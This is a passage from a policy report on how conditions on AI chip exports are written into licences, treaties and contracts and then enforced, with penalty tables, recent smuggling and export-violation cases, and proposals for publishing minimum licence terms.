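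Recipients also need a share in decisions. O'Keefe would let them lead in defining the benefits they want and represent them from the start in shaping the whole package. That is valuable, but a country can choose its benefits and still have no say in its own suspension. Recipients should hold seats on the body that sets standards, and the supplier should not be able to declare a breach alone. The United States may reject such limits for its most sensitive chips, and it would have good reason to if a hostile government could use its vote to delay a suspension. With allies and ordinary commercial buyers, it would lose less control and probably build more trust.

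Compliance costs fall hardest on small countries. A ministry with 500 chips may need export lawyers and security engineers that it cannot hire locally, while a large cloud company can spread the same costs over hundreds of thousands of chips. The IAEA already helps its members build nuclear expertise. An AI agreement could similarly fund training, share inspectors among several countries and exempt small clusters from the most expensive checks. The supplier could pay for this with a fee on each chip it exports, but it would have to avoid passing the whole fee on to the countries it meant to help.

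## Legal instruments and the enforcement of conditions

A government or supplier can put the same condition into an export licence, a general rule, an agreement between governments or a private contract. The choice determines who must obey the condition and who can act on a breach. For example, a ban on Chinese customers may have little effect if only an operator and its chip supplier can enforce it and both profit from renting to those customers.

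### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can monitor it | Remedy for a breach | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporter and the parties that the licence names | The licensing agency and the exporter | Fines, prison, loss of the licence | Very easily, because the agency can revise it without notice |
| General export rule | Anyone who deals in the controlled goods | The licensing agency | Fines, prison, trade blacklisting | Easily, by a new rule |
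| Government accord | The governments, politically but not legally | Each government | Protest, or refusal of future licences | Very easily, because either side can drop it |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | An inspectorate or the other states | Whatever the treaty provides, such as suspension | With difficulty, because the parties must agree |
| Private contract | The companies that sign it | The same companies, through audits | Damages, termination or a court order | Easily, if the signatories agree |
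| Public finance or procurement terms | The company that takes the money | The paying agency and its auditors | Withheld or repaid money, exclusion from later contracts | With difficulty before renewal |

An export licence mainly binds the exporter. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations that covers licences, makes the exporter responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and a licence can require it to collect their signed acknowledgments. BIS should probably require these acknowledgments in every large chip licence, because an operator in Malaysia that never signed one can plausibly claim that it never saw the conditions.

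A general rule also covers people who never applied for a licence, such as an operator that bought its servers from someone else. But because it has to fit thousands of companies, it cannot specify the building, the assessor and the date of each report, as a licence can.

An accord or treaty is valuable because it involves the host government, whose police can enter a data center that American officials can only ask to visit. The companies that run the chips are not parties to these agreements, so the host government usually has to write the condition into its own laws or permits before it can punish violations.

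A public funder has influence over an operator for as long as it still has money to pay out. Suppose a development bank lends an operator $500 million in ten equal instalments and requires a clean report from an assessor before each one. If the operator breached the conditions after the second instalment, it would lose access to the remaining $400 million. Private lenders could use the same method, and they now have a reason to. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises both financiers and operators of foreign data centers to check whether the centers' customers have Chinese owners.

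American procurement law has another advantage. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. A false statement of compliance can count as such a lie if it mattered to the payment. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which rewards the people most likely to notice a breach. However, the Act provides no leverage over a Gulf operator that doesn't need American government money.

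### Penalties under US export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it unlawful to break an export rule, order or licence. Under the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, criminal punishment requires a willful violation, which roughly means the person knew the conduct was illegal. Civil fines do not require willfulness, but some duties, including the licence requirement for remote access, apply only to a company that has knowledge of the relevant facts.

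NYU Compliance & Enforcement quotes a definition of knowledge that includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who stops asking questions when a Singapore customer's bills start going to Shenzhen could therefore have knowledge, even if nobody told him who the customer was.

| Penalty | Maximum or effect | Who imposes it |
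|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | BIS |
| Criminal sentence | $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison | A federal court |
| Forfeiture | Loss of property used in the crime or gained from it | A federal court |
| Denial order | A ban on taking part in American exports | BIS |
| Entity List | Exporters need a licence to supply the listed party, and BIS often refuses | BIS with other agencies |

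The figures for fines and prison come from BIS's *Penalties*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment, so the civil maximum from January 2025 still applies. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4819*, a civil penalty requires notice and a formal hearing, and the government can bar a person convicted of certain crimes from exporting for up to ten years.

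Even the maximum fine may not deter a smuggler. In October 2026 a rack of B300 chips cost about $600,000 outside China and $2.8 million inside, so a smuggler could gain $2.2 million. If BIS valued the transaction at the Chinese price, the maximum fine would be $5.6 million. The smuggler would lose money on average only if the chance of a fine exceeded:

2.2 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 39%

Epoch AI's median assumption is that 25% of smuggling is discovered. If BIS instead used the $600,000 price, the fine could not exceed $1.2 million, and the smuggler would profit even if BIS caught every shipment. Deterrence therefore has to come mainly from prison and forfeiture. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has also argued that the current fines are too low.

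BIS can act much faster against a licence than against a person. It can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order the return of goods already in transit. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it. If an exporter lied about who would use a data center's chips, every shipment under that licence becomes an unlicensed export.

Blacklisting is often the best enforcement tool against a foreign operator, because American courts may be unable to reach its managers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can add a company to the Entity List without proving a crime. A listed operator loses most legal access to new American chips and parts, but it keeps the chips it has, and its owners may try to buy more through a new company.

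### Applied Materials and the Supermicro broker

In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally exporting ion implanters to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials shipped the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without applying for a licence, according to BIS (2026).

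Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million. BIS imposed the maximum penalty, twice the shipments' value, which is uncommon in a settlement, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. BIS concluded that assembly in Korea had not turned the machines into foreign products. The same reasoning could matter to companies that put American AI chips into servers abroad.

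The fine was less than 1% of Applied Materials' annual sales of roughly $28 billion. The settlement includes a suspended denial order, which is probably a bigger threat because the company makes most of its sales abroad. The company must also audit its export compliance and certify the results to BIS. The employees and executives responsible no longer work there. However, the penalty came about four years after the shipments, and the terms BIS announced do not include the return of the machines.

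The only conviction so far in the Supermicro case came on October 8, 2026, when Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to a charge concerning obstruction of justice. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China, including $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes how Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for a government inspection by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move the labels and serial numbers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that Sun then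 lied to the inspecting officer.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, as reported by The Indian Express. The court is due to sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. A third defendant is still a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

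Prison sentences can be much lighter than the maximum. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). In another case, a businessman named Hsu faced up to ten years. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that he and his company, Hao Global, had received more than $50 million from China to help fund a smuggling scheme.

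### What a contract can add

A private contract can require things that the law does not, and its parties can often act within days. An audit right lets the supplier or an outside accountant examine the operator's records. The clause should list those records, allow some unannounced audits and make the operator pay for any audit that uncovers a breach. Without the payment term, a supplier may save money by never auditing.

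The operator also has to pass its duties on to its customers. If it promises not to serve Chinese developers but its customer makes no such promise, the customer can lawfully resell the computing power to them. Each contract in the chain should repeat the ban, require the next contract to repeat it, and let the original supplier enforce it directly.

Termination works well for a cloud provider, which can close the customer's account, but a chip seller that terminates can do little more than stop repairs and future deliveries.

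Money damages are a surprisingly poor fit for oversight conditions. Suppose that an operator rents 2,000 H100s to a barred customer for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour:

2,000 × $2 × 24 × 90 = $8.64 million

The operator earns $8.64 million, but its chip supplier may lose nothing. Ordinary damages compensate the party that sues for its own loss, so the supplier might win almost nothing in court. The parties can fix a sum in advance. If one breach in four comes to light, the sum would need to exceed about $35 million to make the breach unprofitable on average:

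$8.64 million ÷ 0.25 = $34.56 million

American courts may refuse to enforce a clause that sets the sum owed for a breach far above any likely loss, because they treat it as a penalty. English law is somewhat more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court accepted that such a clause can protect a legitimate interest beyond compensation, if the sum is not out of all proportion to that interest. The parties could also set a higher price and refund part of it after each clean audit, which would give the operator a similar incentive with less risk that a court would strike down the term.

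In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds something and releases it when a stated event occurs. The operator could deposit money to cover future damages, so the supplier would not have to collect them across borders. The operator could also deposit its customer records in encrypted form, to be opened only if an arbitrator finds good reason to suspect a breach. This would ease the operator's fear that a chip supplier with stakes in rival cloud providers will read its customer list.

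Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, is useful when they come from different countries. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Arbitration is usually confidential, though, so a regulator may never learn that an arbitrator found a breach. The contract should state that either party may report suspected violations to the regulator and send it the award.

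### Rights for outsiders and regulators

People outside a contract usually cannot sue when a breach harms them, because a contract creates rights mainly for those who sign it. American courts make an exception for outsiders whom the parties intended to benefit, but not for those who would have benefited only incidentally. For example, Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but a Palestinian whose calls the Israeli military stored on Microsoft's servers would struggle to enforce those terms. They might have a claim under privacy law instead.

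Outsiders also have difficulty enforcing contracts with a government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered agreements in which drug companies had promised the government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. The county said the companies had overcharged the clinics, but the court held that the clinics could not sue under the agreements because Congress had left enforcement to the government. Outsiders have little prospect of challenging export decisions either, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of those decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review.

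If anyone harmed by an AI system could sue its chip supplier for breach of contract, suppliers would face claims they could neither predict nor insure. Giving rights to a regulator is more manageable. The contract could name it as an intended beneficiary and grant it the right to:

- receive reports directly from the operator;
- inspect the site and the records;
- ask a court or arbitrator to order compliance;
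- approve or reject any change to these clauses.

Without the last of these, the two companies could delete the regulator's rights whenever those rights became inconvenient. The regulator would not need a right to damages, but it would need legal authority to use the other rights, and a foreign agency may lack that authority.

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for important computing services to give financial regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. Cloud providers accept these terms because they cannot keep banks as customers without them. A government could require similar clauses for any large cluster of AI chips.

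### One breach under four instruments

Suppose an American company sells 10,000 H100s to an operator in Malaysia under an export licence. The licence and the sale contract both forbid the operator to serve Chinese-owned companies, and Malaysia has promised the United States that it will help prevent such rentals. The operator then rents 2,000 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. Those chips total about 32 million TPP, so the rental also breaks the general rule on remote access.

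| Instrument | Who finds out | Who can act | How fast | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS, from a report, a visit or a tip | BIS | A day to suspend the licence, but years to fine anyone | Undelivered chips stay in the United States, and the 2,000 keep running |
| General export rule | The seller, when it checks the operator's customers before the next sale, or BIS | BIS and prosecutors | Days or weeks for an emergency denial order, but years for a conviction | The operator loses access to new American chips |
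| Private contract | The seller, from an audit | The seller | Days to stop repairs, and perhaps two or three weeks to get an emergency order from an arbitrator | The operator may have to close the account |
| Government accord | Malaysian officials, if their law lets them inspect | The Malaysian government | Hours if it is willing, and never if it is not | Officials can close the account and seize the records |

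At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, the 2,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in:

10^25 ÷ (2,000 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 73 days

A criminal case would take far too long to stop that training run, though it might deter the next one. Even a quarterly audit could come too late. The seller could act in time if the operator had to report each large new customer before starting service, but the seller may not want to lose an operator that buys 10,000 chips at a time. BIS has more reason to act but cannot switch off chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian government can, although it may not want to offend China or frighten investors.

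The instruments work better when one requires the use of another. A licence condition could oblige the American seller to put audit and termination rights into its contract, to use them when it finds a breach and to tell BIS within two days. A seller that ignored a breach by its Chinese customer would then be breaking its own licence. This would also help when a foreign operator does not fear an American fine, because the seller would still have reason to enforce the contract to avoid being fined itself.

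### Conditions that lapse with the licence

Under section 750.7(i) of the export regulations, licence conditions on goods already shipped or received stop binding exporters and foreign recipients once those goods no longer need a licence. They can still be punished for earlier violations. BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* explain that the same applies to validated end users, including their continued use of goods that arrived while the conditions were in force.

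There is a fair reason for this rule. Without it, a company that bought chips in May under strict conditions would have to keep obeying them, while a competitor that bought identical chips in August would not. But the rule also lets BIS remove the protections on thousands of installed chips without deciding whether each protection is still needed. This happened to approved companies' chips when the United Arab Emirates' status changed in July 2026.

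BIS can also make such a change without warning, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The Emirati rule took effect on July 10, the day the public could first read it, and the Federal Register published it on July 14. Outside experts had no chance to object before the conditions on remote access lapsed.

A contract can keep a condition in force after the export licence conditions end, but only if the parties word it carefully. For example, the recipient can promise not to rent more than a stated amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies for as long as the chips remain in service. That promise would outlast the licence conditions, whereas a promise to "comply with the export licence" would require nothing once they ended. The recipient may still ask to remove the promise, and the supplier will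 probably agree once its own government no longer cares about the restriction, unless a regulator has to approve the change.

A simpler remedy is for BIS to replace a licence requirement with a licence exception that carries its own conditions, because section 750.7(i) keeps goods subject to the terms of any exception that covers them. Congress could also require BIS to give 60 days' notice before it lifts controls on advanced chips and to list the conditions that would end. Some conditions should end, such as costly inspections of chips that are too old to matter. Giving each condition its own expiry date, with a review beforehand, would be safer than making them all depend on the licence.

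### Secret terms

The conditions on the chips that BIS approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 are still secret, and Project Nimbus also has confidential terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone enforces them.

Congress has somewhat better access than the public. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence information confidential, but the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request it if they know what to ask for. The committee generally cannot disclose confidential material unless it decides that withholding the material is contrary to the national interest. US law also requires the State Department to send Congress international agreements, including some non-binding ones, but this duty does not cover private cloud contracts.

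Companies have good reasons to want secrecy, since a contract may reveal prices, future capacity and customers' names, which would help a competitor. Security officials have reasons too. If a published clause required inspectors to investigate any unexplained gap above 10%, a cheater would keep the gap at 9%. A government may also accept inspections in private that it would refuse in public, where they could look like a surrender of sovereignty.

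These arguments justify keeping details secret, but not basic duties such as monthly reports or an assessor's visits. Secrecy also has a commercial cost. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports chip exports to the Gulf, argued that publishing the requirements would give chipmakers and data center operators the certainty they need to invest. Alvarez & Marsal note that KAUST and G42 both had individually negotiated conditions and top-level government support, which the next large projects are unlikely to get. Developers of those projects will need standard terms they can read before applying.

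BIS could publish minimum terms for every large chip licence and keep the sensitive details private:

| Subject | What to publish | What to keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Which kinds of customer the operator must refuse | The names of its customers |
| Reports | How often the operator reports, and to whom | The contents |
| Inspections | The minimum number of visits, and whether inspectors may arrive unannounced | Dates, and the signs that trigger an investigation |
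| Security | The standard that the site must meet, and who assesses it | Building plans and network defenses |
| Breaches | The possible penalties, and who decides on them | Evidence in open investigations |
| Commercial terms | Any public subsidy | Prices and future capacity |

An independent lawyer could read each private contract in full and certify publicly that it contains the minimum terms. BIS could also publish yearly totals of its inspections, confirmed breaches and penalties. These totals would give some idea of whether anyone enforces the conditions, and they would not identify any customers.

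Any duty to publish also has to cover later changes. BIS publishes a general rule lifting conditions in the Federal Register, but it can soften a single licence without anyone outside the deal knowing. If BIS had to publish a short notice within 30 days of each waiver of a minimum term, Congress could ask why it had granted the waiver.
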